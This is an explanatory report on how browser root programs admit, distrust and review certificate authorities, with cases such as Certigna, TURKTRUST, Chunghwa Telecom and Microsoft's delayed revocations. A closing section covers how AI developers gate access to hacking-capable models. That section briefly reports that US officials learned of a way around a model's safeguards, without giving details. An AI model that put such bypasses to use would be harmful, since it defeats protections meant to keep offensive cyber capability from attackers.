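Authority to act alone is probably necessary for an emergency block. Mozilla and Google blocked eMudhra's keys without having to persuade a committee of CAs or get eMudhra's consent. eMudhra says it revoked the intermediates within 14 hours of discovering the problem, which is quick for a CA, but Firefox users already had protection by then. Comparing the four programs can't show how much time this authority saves, because all of them have it and none has to ask permission first.

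Staffing could explain part of the gap. Wayne's report arrived on a Saturday. Mozilla and Google acted that evening, Apple on Monday and Microsoft on Tuesday. Apple and Microsoft may have had nobody on call, or they may have tested more cautiously before acting. None of the companies has said who was working that weekend.

Secrecy is the least supported explanation for speed. The early silence gave programs and software makers time to act before attackers learned of the weak keys, which helped Mozilla as much as Apple. It made a slow response less dangerous, but there is no sign that it made any response faster. Keeping methods permanently secret doesn't seem to help either. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, publishes the code that reads Google's block list but not the process that generates the list, yet Firefox had its own block in place on the same day.

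## What happens when a program is wrong, and can a CA appeal?

A CA can ask a root program to reconsider, but Apple, Microsoft and Google offer no appeal to anyone outside the program. In the clearest known case of an error, Microsoft announced that it would remove a French CA, then dropped the plan within five days. A Turkish CA says that its application to Apple went unanswered for more than two years, and it gave up selling website certificates.

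Most of the evidence for errors comes from the CAs, because the programs seldom give their own version.

### A missing document at Microsoft

On 17 December 2015, Microsoft (2015) announced that it would remove a group of CAs from Windows the following month. It had tightened its technical and audit rules in June. Microsoft said the CAs had either chosen to leave or would not meet the new rules, but it didn't say which reason applied to which CA. The group consisted of 20 CAs from 11 countries, according to CIO's *Microsoft move to revoke trust in 20 root certificates could wreak havoc*.

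Microsoft's removal plan surprised at least two of the CAs. Certigna, a French CA with more than 7,000 customers, learned of it from the announcement. PostSignum, which the Czech post office runs, told CIO that it had heard nothing from Microsoft about a removal and that Microsoft had confirmed its audit was valid until December 2016.

Yannick Leplard, who worked for Certigna's parent company, blamed a new contract that CAs were supposed to sign in June. He said Certigna had received only a draft marked "For review only", so it signed the draft. The reseller TBS Certificates gave a similar account in *Microsoft could remove Certigna root from browsers because of a misplaced document* (2015). It reported on 18 December that Microsoft could not find a legal document and had been too quick to treat Certigna as inactive. On 22 December it added that Certigna had confirmed the misunderstanding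 and that the root would stay.

The two accounts are consistent, since Microsoft would have had no signed contract on file if it had never sent the final version. But both come from Certigna's side. Microsoft told CIO that the CAs on the list had failed to meet its audit requirements despite having several months to comply, which doesn't match Certigna's story. Microsoft fairly clearly changed its mind, but it is much less clear who lost or forgot the document.

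The mistake did limited harm because Microsoft published the list before acting on it, although it had already advised the CAs' customers to buy replacements elsewhere. Certigna needed only a reply from someone at Microsoft, not a formal appeal. If the program replies, informal contact like this is enough to settle a dispute about a missing document, but it helps less when the program has decided that a CA is untrustworthy.

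### TURKTRUST and Apple's silence

The Turkish CA TURKTRUST had given the root programs a reason to be careful by mistakenly issuing intermediate CA certificates to customers who should have received ordinary website certificates. In a statement archived by the CA/Browser Forum (2013), the company blamed a faulty data migration during a 2011 system upgrade and denied that anyone had attacked it. Coates, Mozilla's director of security assurance, announced that Mozilla had suspended the inclusion of one of TURKTRUST's roots.

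TURKTRUST then struggled to get new roots accepted. In April 2014 Turktrust (2014) told the Forum that the software company Oracle had rejected it without giving a reason and told it to reapply in six months. Oracle didn't respond when TURKTRUST asked what to improve. Google had approved a root for Android but would not say when users would get it. TURKTRUST said it was not complaining, and asked for objective criteria and a timetable that applicants could follow.

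By 2016 Microsoft, Mozilla and Google had accepted TURKTRUST's new roots, but Apple had sent nothing except "a few automated acknowledgement messages" since the company applied in mid-2014. Nergiz (2016), in *Announcement for Suspension of TURKTRUST SSL Business*, told the Forum that the company was suspending its website certificate business. Its old, widely accepted roots were nearing the end of their life, and from October it could no longer issue certificates from them.

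The company planned to continue its audits until the website certificates it had already issued expired. In 2018 it told Mozilla that it had failed to reach the right people through Apple's offices in Turkey and the United States, and that it would stop paying for the audits and insurance that a website CA needs. The Bugzilla ticket *Remove TÜRKTRUST Elektronik Sertifika Hizmet Sağlayıcısı H5 root cert* records that Mozilla then removed the root too, because it had no current audit. Apple's silence therefore contributed to TURKTRUST's removal from Mozilla's program, which had already accepted it.

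The only public account of this comes from TURKTRUST, but its 2016 and 2018 statements are consistent, and it made the first to a body that Apple belongs to. Apple may well have had a good reason to keep the company out, given the earlier mistake. If Apple had refused outright, TURKTRUST would have known to fix something or stop spending money. Instead, it got automatic replies for two years and had to guess which to do.

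One later applicant, writing anonymously on Apple's user forum in April 2019, made a similar complaint. It said it had applied in January and had since received only automatic acknowledgements. Nobody replied before the thread closed. This is weak evidence, because nobody has verified the post, and three months is a short wait when Mozilla tells applicants to expect up to two years. But it suggests that TURKTRUST's experience of automatic replies was not unique.

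### Chrome's case against Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

Google's decision to distrust two CAs in 2025 is harder to judge. Both had broken rules, and the public record of what they did is long.

On 30 May 2025, Google gave Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecoms company, and Netlock, a Hungarian CA, 62 days' notice of a cut-off at the end of 31 July. It gave the same explanation for both, citing a pattern of compliance failures, unmet promises to improve, and no measurable progress in response to incident reports, but it named no incident.

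Public bodies in both countries had to work out the details for themselves. Hungary's national cyber security institute, NBSZ-NKI, searched Mozilla's Bugzilla for likely causes, and its *CTI Riport NETLOCK gyökértanúsítvány megbízhatóságának várható megszűnéséről a Google platformjain* (2025) lists three problems. Netlock had left an expired certificate on a test website for 23 days, failed to register four new intermediates in the CCADB on time, and missed deadlines for weekly updates on open incidents. The institute thought Netlock had probably lost its place because of these or similar failings, though none looked serious alone. It counted 1,716 certificates that would need a new supplier at renewal, including 166 for Hungarian government sites.

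In Taiwan the job fell to the Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates official misconduct. Its *調查報告* ("Investigation Report"), completed after questioning officials in March 2026, also notes that Google had not said which rules Chunghwa broke. Investigators asked Chunghwa and the Ministry of Digital Affairs for a list of incidents at the government's website CA, which Chunghwa ran for the ministry. The list contains eight incidents in about a year.

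Two incidents were much larger than the rest. In March 2024 Chunghwa found that 6,450 certificates had an error in a field, and in May it found that 12,911 had the wrong country code. The rules gave it five days to revoke each batch, but it took about eight weeks to revoke the first and five to revoke the second. Meanwhile, commenters on Bugzilla told it that a CA that can't revoke certificates on time shouldn't be a CA. The ministry's officials argued that more than 6,000 government websites each had to install their own replacements. The Control Yuan pointed out that the rules make no exception for this.

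### A private warning and a public compliment

Chunghwa had warning of trouble from two earlier refusals by Google. It wanted to use one of its newer roots to sign a certificate for the government CA, which required Google's approval, and Google refused in June 2024 and again in January 2025. According to the Control Yuan, Google said in the second refusal that it saw no real commitment to improve and that Chunghwa still did not fully understand Chrome's policy. The ministry took this as notice that Chrome would stop trusting the government CA, and from March it had government websites add certificates from a second supplier.

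The refusals also led Chunghwa to make a new mistake. In February 2025 it tried to move the government sites quickly to another of its own CAs, and reissued 11,739 certificates in bulk. It forgot to check the sites' CAA records, in which a domain's owner lists the CAs that may issue certificates for it. Chrome's team noticed the surge and alerted the company on 1 March.

Chunghwa responded much faster this time. Kuo reported on Bugzilla, in *Chunghwa Telecom*, that the company revoked all but four of the 11,860 affected certificates that same day. Chrome's team congratulated the company and called its handling "a case study in CA improvement over time".

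Less than three months later, Google cited a lack of measurable progress. This does not quite contradict its earlier compliment, which was about one mass revocation. The questions that came with the compliment turned up more problems. Chunghwa submitted a screenshot to show how the government CA checked CAA records. Chrome's team saw in it that the domain's owner had authorised only GlobalSign, a different company, but the government CA had still issued the certificate. Chunghwa then found that its system did not block such certificates. It also accepted Google's view that the deadline for the March revocations had been 24 hours, which it had missed for the last four revocations.

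So Google had solid grounds for doubt, but it didn't explain in its notice how it weighed the improvement it had praised against the failures it found afterwards. A second reviewer could have asked about this.

### How the two CAs answered

Chunghwa said that its removal "was definitely not due to any certificate vulnerabilities or private key leaks", according to Focus Taiwan's *Google Chrome to distrust newer Chunghwa Telecom digital certificates* (2025). Google had complained about compliance, however, not stolen keys. Chunghwa said it had been late in adjusting some procedures to new Chrome requirements, but now complied. The Control Yuan attributed the loss of trust to missed revocation deadlines, and also criticised the ministry for failing to see how serious the missed deadlines were.

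Netlock did not contest the decision. In a notice to customers, it acknowledged the decision, said it was working to regain trust, and promised to keep selling website certificates from partner companies (NETLOCK, 2025).

At least one specialist thought Google was right. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* treated the announcement as another example of CAs failing to learn what root programs expect.

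The other programs did not all reach the same conclusion. Apple had already set a cut-off for Netlock in November 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), but Focus Taiwan reported that Safari and Edge would go on accepting Chunghwa's certificates. Mozilla set a cut-off of 15 April 2025 for Chunghwa's old root without distrusting the whole company (Taipei Times, 2025). That cut-off looks routine, because the date matches the first stage of Mozilla's age limit for roots. Google may have judged Chunghwa's record more harshly than the others did, or just acted sooner.

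The dispute also created expenses and work for people who had no part in it. Taiwan's ministry paid another CA NT$83 million for two years of certificates, though it says it had planned to use a second supplier anyway. Website administrators had to switch certificates by hand, and the Control Yuan thought the cost of their time was too hard to estimate.

Chunghwa reduced the impact by reissuing its customers' certificates just before the cut-off. Jing and Chen (2025) report in *CHT completes Google certificate renewal, aims to restore trust list by 2Q26* that Chunghwa finished on 25 July and that the new certificates were valid for up to a year. Google had mentioned this option in its notice but warned that it would only postpone the move to another CA.

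### Has either regained Chrome's trust?

Chunghwa has tried to regain its place by applying again. Soon after the announcement, it said it would immediately begin applying for a new root, according to TVBS News, and it hoped to finish its compliance work by March 2026. On 31 December 2025 it announced that it had finished a six-month overhaul, and Jing and Chan report in *Chunghwa Telecom upgrades certificate governance, applies for Chrome root trust list* that it was applying to rejoin Chrome's store.

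Progress since then seems to have been slow. Chunghwa also applied to Mozilla, and the ticket *Add Chunghwa Telecom CHT TrustRoot CA* shows that the request was still at the first stage in January 2026. In March an outsider noticed that a test page meant to display a revoked certificate showed a valid one, and Kuo had to report this as another incident. In a separate report, Kuo wrote that the government CA planned to shut down in mid-2026. There appears to be no public report that Chrome has restored trust in Chunghwa. Netlock gave no date for its own return, and its progress is unclear.

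### Five elements of a fair procedure

A fair procedure would give a CA notice, reasons, a chance to respond, review by someone who did not make the decision, and a way to rejoin the program. The table compares the programs' rules and announcements with what the programs have done.

| Element | Google | Apple | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No general minimum; 62 days for Chunghwa and Netlock | No minimum on its page of changes; Entrust's notice apparently came after the cut-off | Normally seven days after a security incident, but none guaranteed in exceptional circumstances; Certigna learned of its planned removal from a public announcement |
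| Reasons | No duty to justify decisions on admission; general public reasons for several removals | One general sentence for five CAs; TURKTRUST says it got no answer | No duty to justify a rejection; one shared explanation for 20 CAs in 2015 and none for Entrust |
| Chance to respond | Public questions and answers about each incident; no stated procedure after a decision | None described; TURKTRUST says it could not reach the right people | A CA may propose an alternative after a security incident; Certigna settled its case by direct contact |
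| Review by someone else | None | None | None |
| Route back | A new application; Chunghwa has made one, with no reported result | None described | None described; closed to new CAs as of March 2026 |

Of the three programs, Google's is the best at giving reasons and letting CAs respond. But when a CA answers questions on Bugzilla, it is explaining an incident. Google doesn't have to tell the CA that it is considering removal, and the CA gets no formal opportunity to argue for something milder. Chunghwa, for example, might have had a decent argument for restricting its government CA to particular domains, which Google's rules allow, because that CA served mainly Taiwanese government sites. Google might still have refused, since it wants CAs that serve all browser users.

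Public comment doesn't fill the gap in the fourth row. In *Public Discussion of Cybertrust Japan's SecureSign Root CA16*, Mozilla's Wilson (2026) opened a six-week discussion of a new root, explaining that the process was meant to promote openness and that each program would make its own decision. Commenters can point out an error but can't make a program correct it.

A court might be able to help a CA, but none of the public statements by Certigna, TURKTRUST, Chunghwa and Netlock described above mentions a lawsuit, a settlement or a complaint to a competition authority. TURKTRUST took its problem to the CA/Browser Forum, which cannot make Apple reply, and Chunghwa chose to reapply. Four CAs are too few to show that no CA has ever sued a root program, and a private settlement might never become known. However, a CA that hopes to return has a reason not to sue, because it needs the goodwill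 of the company that runs the program.

### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

The programs can reply, with good reason, that they keep their lists to protect users and that no CA has a right to be on them. Wrongly keeping a dangerous CA puts millions of people who have never heard of it at risk, whereas a sound CA that is wrongly removed loses business and its customers buy certificates elsewhere. The first mistake is worse, so a program should remove a CA when in doubt. NBSZ-NKI, writing about a CA from its own country, called it a virtue of the system that a CA can lose its trusted status over even small administrative failings.

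Appeals could also give CAs a reason to delay. Chunghwa had taken weeks to revoke certificates that the rules required it to revoke within days. A CA like that would benefit from every month that an appeal kept it on the list, while users would bear the risk.

This is a convincing argument against suspending a removal during an appeal, but a much weaker one against a review that leaves the removal in place. In October 2026 Google blocked eMudhra's weak keys at once. According to *eMudhra 弱私鑰事件的後續處置與 macOS 命令列工具* (2026), Chrome's team described the block as emergency containment, with more work to follow. Google did that later work itself, but it could have given it to someone who had no part in the first decision, and users would have been just as safe.

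Most of the cases in this section were not emergencies. Google was prepared to accept new certificates from Chunghwa and Netlock for another 62 days, and older ones until they expired. A review during those two months would not have exposed users to any certificate that Google's plan did not already allow. Microsoft had a similar interval between its announcement and the removals planned for January 2016. A review of TURKTRUST's application would not have put Apple's users at risk, because the new roots would have stayed out of the store until the review ended.

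A program that acts before a review can still ruin a CA that turns out to be right. The CA's customers may have left by the time it wins, and the program can't immediately restore its root to every device. Apple usually adds roots only twice a year. A review would therefore need a short deadline, perhaps 30 days, and should finish before the cut-off whenever the program has given enough notice.

Finding reviewers would also be difficult, since many of the people who understand this field work for CAs or browser makers. Keeping their task narrow would help. They could check whether the program had its facts right, followed its own rules and considered a milder measure, and leave the program to judge whether the CA was worth the risk. Such a review would have found Certigna's missing contract and obliged Apple to answer TURKTRUST, but it would probably have left Chunghwa's removal in place.

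## What limits the power of the root programs?

Public evidence and competition between root stores are the main limits on the programs' power, but neither can force a program to admit a CA. Users and companies can overrule a program only on their own devices. EU law offers something closer to an outside appeal, but only for one type of certificate, and the technical standards for it don't apply until January 2027. Google and Microsoft run CAs that their own programs judge, and outsiders can't easily tell whether those CAs get special treatment.

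### Evidence that anyone can read

Outsiders can often assess a decision even when a program says little about it, because audit statements, applications and incident reports are public. For example, Hungary's cyber security institute used the incident tracker to work out Google's probable reasons for removing Netlock.

Mozilla hosts or runs much of this record. Besides the tracker, it publishes lists of the roots it has removed, dashboards of incidents and applications, and a page on auditors' mistakes. It also runs a mailing list for policy debates. The six-week discussions of applications take place on a separate CCADB list.

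Of the closed programs, Google relies on Mozilla's work most openly, since it questions CAs on the tracker. Apple and Microsoft participate less visibly. In a long 2025 thread about Microsoft's own CA, all the questions recognisably from a root program came from Google or Mozilla.

This check therefore depends heavily on Mozilla, whose browser is the least used of the four. If Mozilla stopped hosting the tracker, Google would presumably need a replacement but would not have to make it public.

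Mozilla also publishes grounds for refusing or removing a certificate authority. Its *Root Inclusion Considerations* lists, for example, close ties to a spyware company and lying about a problem. But Mozilla reserves the right to refuse for other reasons and accepts no obligation to explain its decisions.

### Two logs missing from Apple's list

Public evidence does not help when a program handles a matter entirely in private. In December 2025 Andrew Ayer, whose company SSLMate monitors certificates, noticed that two new Certificate Transparency logs run by DigiCert were missing from Apple's list of approved logs. Certificates that relied on either log would not work on Apple devices.

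Ayer could not tell why, but suggested in agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) that DigiCert might have forgotten to tell Apple about the logs, or that Apple might be delaying them. Apple has no public tracker for logs where an outsider could check.

Chrome, which does have one, was also late in adding two new logs, but Ayer could explain that delay. Chrome normally adds a log after 30 days of successful monitoring, but someone had mistakenly set the timer to 70 days.

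The CAs were partly to blame for the broken certificates, since they should have used only logs that both Apple and Chrome listed as usable. But the failures also affected some website owners who had done nothing wrong. In January 2026 a reader told Ayer that a relative's business website was showing warnings in Safari. The hosting company, GoDaddy, had supplied a certificate in late December that relied on one of the missing logs.

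### Competition between root stores

A public CA needs all four root programs to trust it, so competition among them does little to reduce the effect of a refusal by one. Competition does more to limit the harm from a bad admission, because a CA that only one program trusts has little to sell and can endanger fewer people.

In 2025, Microsoft trusted the root of Fina, a Croatian CA, but Google, Apple and Mozilla did not. Unmitigated Risk counted about 201 unexpired certificates from Fina, a negligible share of the total. Most people's browsers would have rejected a false certificate from Fina, but the other programs' caution did not protect people who used Edge on Windows. Unmitigated Risk argued that Fina clearly failed Microsoft's own test, which requires a CA to provide broad value to Windows customers and the internet community.

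An Edge user worried about Microsoft's list could switch to Chrome, although other Windows software would still use that list. Switching doesn't help on an iPhone, where Chrome and Edge have to use Apple's list. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let other companies use their own browser engines, the software that loads and displays web pages. That might eventually let them use their own root stores too. But according to Open Web Advocacy's *Let browsers compete on iOS*, an open letter from late 2026, no browser maker has yet managed to move its EU users to its own engine. The signatories have a commercial interest in changing this.

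Competition between browsers also protects large CAs better than small ones. In 2025 the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt accounted for about 47% of unexpired certificates and DigiCert for 22%, according to Unmitigated Risk. A browser that rejected either would show warnings on a huge number of websites, and many users would try another browser. Removing a CA with 200 certificates carries no such risk. Still, browser makers distrusted Symantec's roots even though it was once one of the largest CAs.

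### Trusting a root locally

People who control their own devices can usually override the root store by adding a root or rejecting one that the browser accepts. Recent versions of Chrome include a certificate manager that lets users do both.

Chrome gives users more power to remove trust than to add it. According to Google, Chrome always applies a local decision to distrust a root. But it accepts a locally added root only on connections that use TCP, not on those that use QUIC, the newer of the two protocols by which it reaches websites. Users also can't override Microsoft's Disallow measure or Apple's blocks.

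Local trust is of little use to a CA that wants to serve the public. A furniture shop can't ask every customer to install a root before buying a chair. Customers would also be unwise to agree, because whoever holds the root's key could then impersonate other websites to them. Some governments have forced people to install a root, and Mozilla counts a CA's association with such a government as a reason for concern.

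### The EU's Article 45

EU law restricts browser makers more directly. Under the eIDAS regulation on electronic identification, national authorities approve CAs to issue "qualified" website certificates, which identify the organisation behind a site. Article 45, revised in 2024, requires browser makers to recognise these certificates and show the organisation's identity in a user-friendly way. It also rules out mandatory requirements for the certificates beyond those in the regulation. Small browser companies are exempt for their first five years.

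A browser maker can still take precautions against particular certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. It must promptly explain its concerns and precautions in writing to the European Commission, the national supervisor, the certificate's owner and the CA. The supervisor then investigates. If the certificate keeps its qualified status, the supervisor asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

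This is the closest thing to an outside appeal against a root program. The browser maker can act first, but it must give reasons and someone else must review the action. The permitted grounds are narrower than the programs' own. Google, for example, could not justify such a measure by arguing that a CA adds too little value for Chrome's users.

How much this limits the root stores depends on what browser makers must do to "recognise" a certificate. The preamble to the revised law lets them choose how they check domains and encrypt traffic. On that reading, Chrome could keep using its own list to decide whether a connection is secure, and use the EU's list only to show who runs the site.

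EU Implementing Regulation 2025/2527 allows a CA to issue a qualified certificate on its own or tie it to another certificate. A website could therefore use an ordinary certificate from a CA in Chrome's root store to secure the connection and a qualified one to show its identity.

Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, wanted to go further and exempt EU-approved CAs from having to join browsers' root programs at all. Browser makers would then depend on national supervisors to keep out careless CAs. Supervisors and browser makers already disagree about Fina, which is on the EU's list of approved issuers although three of the four root programs don't trust its root.

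The implementing regulation applies from 6 January 2027, according to the text in iGrant.io's *eIDAS*. As of early December 2026, it was too soon to know how strictly the EU would enforce the duty or how browser makers would use the security exception.

### Companies that judge their own CAs

Google's root program decides whether Chrome trusts Google Trust Services, and Microsoft's decides whether Windows trusts Microsoft PKI Services. According to Unmitigated Risk, the two CAs accounted for about 9% and 3% of unexpired certificates in 2025.

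Either company could be lenient towards its own CA or harsh towards competitors. Google's P-256 deadline affects Google Trust Services most, which suggests that Google doesn't always favour its own CA.

The companies also have power over each other. Google Trust Services needs to be in Microsoft's store, and Microsoft's CA needs to be in Chrome's, so neither company can make its own CA acceptable everywhere. This is a useful check on favouritism, but it also gives each company a reason not to punish the other's CA, for fear of retaliation. There is no direct evidence that either has held back for this reason.

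### Microsoft's 75 million certificates

In July 2024 Microsoft PKI Services mistakenly stated in the document describing its practices that its website certificates did not include keyEncipherment, a setting that specifies one permitted use of a key. The certificates had always included it. Under the Baseline Requirements, a CA must revoke certificates within five days of learning that they don't match its stated practices.

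An outside researcher reported the mismatch on 25 April 2025. According to Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services*, it affected 100,322,979 certificates, of which 75,361,465 had not expired. Microsoft missed the deadline and opened a public report about the failure on 9 May.

Microsoft said the main obstacle was the size of its revocation lists, the files software downloads to check which certificates a CA has cancelled. Revoking all 75 million certificates at once would have produced lists of more than 600 MB, too large for many programs. Microsoft instead planned to revoke them in weekly batches from 28 May to 15 November and keep each list below 10 MB.

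Under this plan, Microsoft would revoke about 15 million certificates and let about 56 million expire, by one commenter's count. By 22 August it had revoked 7.6 million, while 36.9 million had expired and 26.6 million were still valid. Lijun Liao, another commenter, objected that Microsoft was revoking certificates that were about to expire anyway. Microsoft replied that expired certificates drop off the list, which makes room for more.

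Google's Chrome team challenged the size limit, which came from a recommendation by Microsoft's own root program. The team listed larger files from other CAs, including one of 99 MB, and said it knew of no problems with them. Microsoft answered that one of its services had reported failures at about 5 MB on Android devices with little memory.

Microsoft could also have revoked the four intermediates that had issued the certificates. Mozilla said this would have made the problem easier to handle in Firefox. But Microsoft had no replacements ready, and revoking the intermediates would have broken correctly issued certificates too. DigiCert had signed the intermediates so that they would work on older devices that didn't trust Microsoft's root. Microsoft estimated that such devices produced 4% of the traffic to the services concerned.

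Google interpreted Microsoft's answers to mean that Microsoft was putting business decisions ahead of the Baseline Requirements. It pointed out that Microsoft's customers could have used another certificate authority, and said that Microsoft had been unprepared to follow the rules and still seemed to be.

One commenter called Microsoft "too-big-to-fail" and predicted that no program would distrust it. Another questioned whether cloud providers and the makers of browsers and operating systems should run public CAs at all. But one defended Microsoft, comparing the revocation rule to recalling washing machines because of a typo in the manual.

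A commenter asked whether Microsoft PKI Services would recommend its approach to Microsoft's root program as a standard for other CAs. Microsoft said it would not, and said the root program operates independently of Microsoft PKI Services. Outsiders have little evidence they can use to test that claim.

The questions did lead to changes. Microsoft, which had already been working on splitting its revocation lists into smaller files, promised to keep spare intermediates ready and brought forward its target for switching customers to new intermediates from April to the end of February 2026. It also planned to cut the default life of its certificates to 100 days from September 2025 and 47 days from March 2026, though customers could ask for exceptions. As of 22 August 2025, no root program had announced any restriction on Microsoft in the thread.

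### Did Microsoft get special treatment?

Other CAs have also missed revocation deadlines, with different results.

| CA | Problem | Certificates | Time allowed | What the CA did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt, 2021 | Valid for one second too long | About 185 million | Five days | Decided not to revoke them |
| Chunghwa Telecom, March 2024 | Error in a field | 6,450 | Five days | Took about eight weeks |
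| Chunghwa Telecom, May 2024 | Wrong country code | 12,911 | Five days | Took about five weeks |
| DigiCert, July 2024 | Faulty check of domain control | 83,267 | 24 hours | Took five days |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Error in its practices document | About 75 million still valid | Five days | Planned to revoke about 15 million over nearly six months |

Like Microsoft, Let's Encrypt and DigiCert have each missed a deadline without losing trust. Smaller CAs miss deadlines too. In October 2025 the Chinese CA SHECA postponed its remaining revocations by eight days, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *SHECA* (2025).

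The reasons for DigiCert's delay are disputed. BTW Media's *DigiCert's revocation deadline turned certificate validation into an uptime accountability test* describes DigiCert as choosing to delay after discussing the impact with root programs and others. Microsoft's incident report attributes the delay to a temporary restraining order. Chrome's team said in Mozilla Bugzilla's *DigiCert* that it had no authority to grant exceptions and had not demanded a specific course of action. It left DigiCert to weigh the risks.

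Google was much harsher with Chunghwa, announcing the CA's removal on 30 May 2025, two days after Microsoft began its slow revocations. Chunghwa had revoked both batches, whereas Microsoft planned to let most of its affected certificates expire. Revocation was also easier for Microsoft, because more than 90% of those certificates were no longer in use and it could renew over 99% centrally. Chunghwa's government customers had to install replacements themselves.

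Other differences favour Microsoft. Chunghwa's certificates contained errors, while Microsoft's only contradicted a badly edited document. Microsoft also had to revoke thousands of times as many certificates, which made the size of its revocation lists a real problem. Google had a longer record of incidents to hold against Chunghwa, though Microsoft did report another revocation failure in June 2025.

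One of Entrust's incidents in 2024 also began with an error in its practices document. The error affected just over 6,000 certificates, but Google distrusted Entrust for its long record, not for that incident alone.

These cases don't prove that Google favoured Microsoft because Microsoft also runs a root program. Google may have been lenient because removing Microsoft's CA would have disrupted many cloud services, or because it thought the error was harmless. Google has not said how many missed deadlines it will tolerate, so outsiders can't tell whether it held Microsoft to the same standard as Chunghwa.

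## How do AI developers choose which defenders get access?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its strongest hacking model to about 50 organisations it had chosen. It now takes applications from security teams and independent researchers, under published rules on identity, evidence and security. OpenAI verified applicants' identities from the start, but first offered its newest cyber model to only some of its approved customers. The US government helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest level of access, and in June it decided which organisations could use the company's strongest model at all.

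Developers restrict these models because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models therefore block most cyber work. Defenders can still use them for everyday tasks such as reviewing their own code, but need permission for much of the rest.

### The first fifty organisations

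Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The company gave members access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All three companies with closed root programs are on the list. Anthropic said more than 40 other organisations had access, but did not name them.

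Anthropic said it chose the named partners because their systems made up a large part of what attackers could target worldwide, and the others because they built or maintained critical software. It did not explain how it had compared candidates or whether it had turned any away, and it described no way for an ordinary company to apply. Open-source maintainers, who look after software that anyone can use and modify, could ask for access through a separate program.

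Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for members. After using the credits, members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic suggested in the same announcement that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be best placed to run this work. As of December 2026, Anthropic was still doing its own vetting.

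### From 50 members to 200

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic had to be satisfied with each organisation's security before giving it access.

Anthropic said more about its reasons this time, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, it said, and for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That figure was an estimate for most members, not a minimum for joining, so an organisation that serves far fewer people, such as a city's water utility, might badly need help but could not tell from the figure whether it had a chance.

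Anthropic did not name the new members. However, the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Demand far exceeded the number of places. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for the model. Anthropic was then still working on a formal program for deciding who would get its less restricted models. Companies with good contacts at Anthropic may have had an advantage, although there is no public evidence that lobbying changed any decision.

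### Washington's list

Soon afterwards, Anthropic temporarily lost control of its access list. It had just released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, for selected organisations. On 12 June the US government ordered it to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

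The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and thought it revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The order did not cover older models, so Glasswing members could presumably keep using Mythos Preview.

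US officials had also objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to some partners they considered too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Neither side has shown publicly who was right about that company, but the case shows that two organisations with access to good information can disagree about who counts as a safe defender.

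On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions listed in an annex to his letter. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) noted that it was unclear which companies would be on the list. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

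Similarly, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model the same day to a short list of government-approved partners and complained that such government reviews were not sustainable.

The government relaxed its controls on Anthropic's models four days later, and Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again. But foreign users had learned that their access could depend on the US government as well as Anthropic. Semafor reported that this frustrated European officials and other American allies.

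Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it objected to the procedure and argued that the law should provide one that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An organisation left out of Glasswing could have made a similar complaint about Anthropic, which had not told outsiders how it chose members. But a company has no general duty to sell its product to everyone, and the government's order disrupted many more people.

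### Anthropic's three tiers

In April, Anthropic opened its free Cyber Verification Program, a second route to access for security professionals outside Glasswing. Members could do legitimate security work with fewer interruptions, but the program covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, which were less capable than Mythos.

On 6 October Anthropic combined the two routes. The expanded program has three tiers, and the table gives their terms as of early December. A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, made with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A red team is a group that carries out such attacks.

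| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
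| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| US government's role | None mentioned | None mentioned | Reviews every applicant with Anthropic |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. A freelance researcher with a paid account who passes the Defense Access checks can therefore use a newer model than the one Anthropic gave to 50 organisations in April. Anthropic now controls access mainly by limiting what each group can do with the models.

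Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier and do not need new approval for current models. New applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what work Red Team Access doesn't let them do. Running a power grid is not enough by itself, since Anthropic expects most such operators to need only Defense Access. Some early members might therefore not qualify if they applied today.

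### What an applicant has to prove

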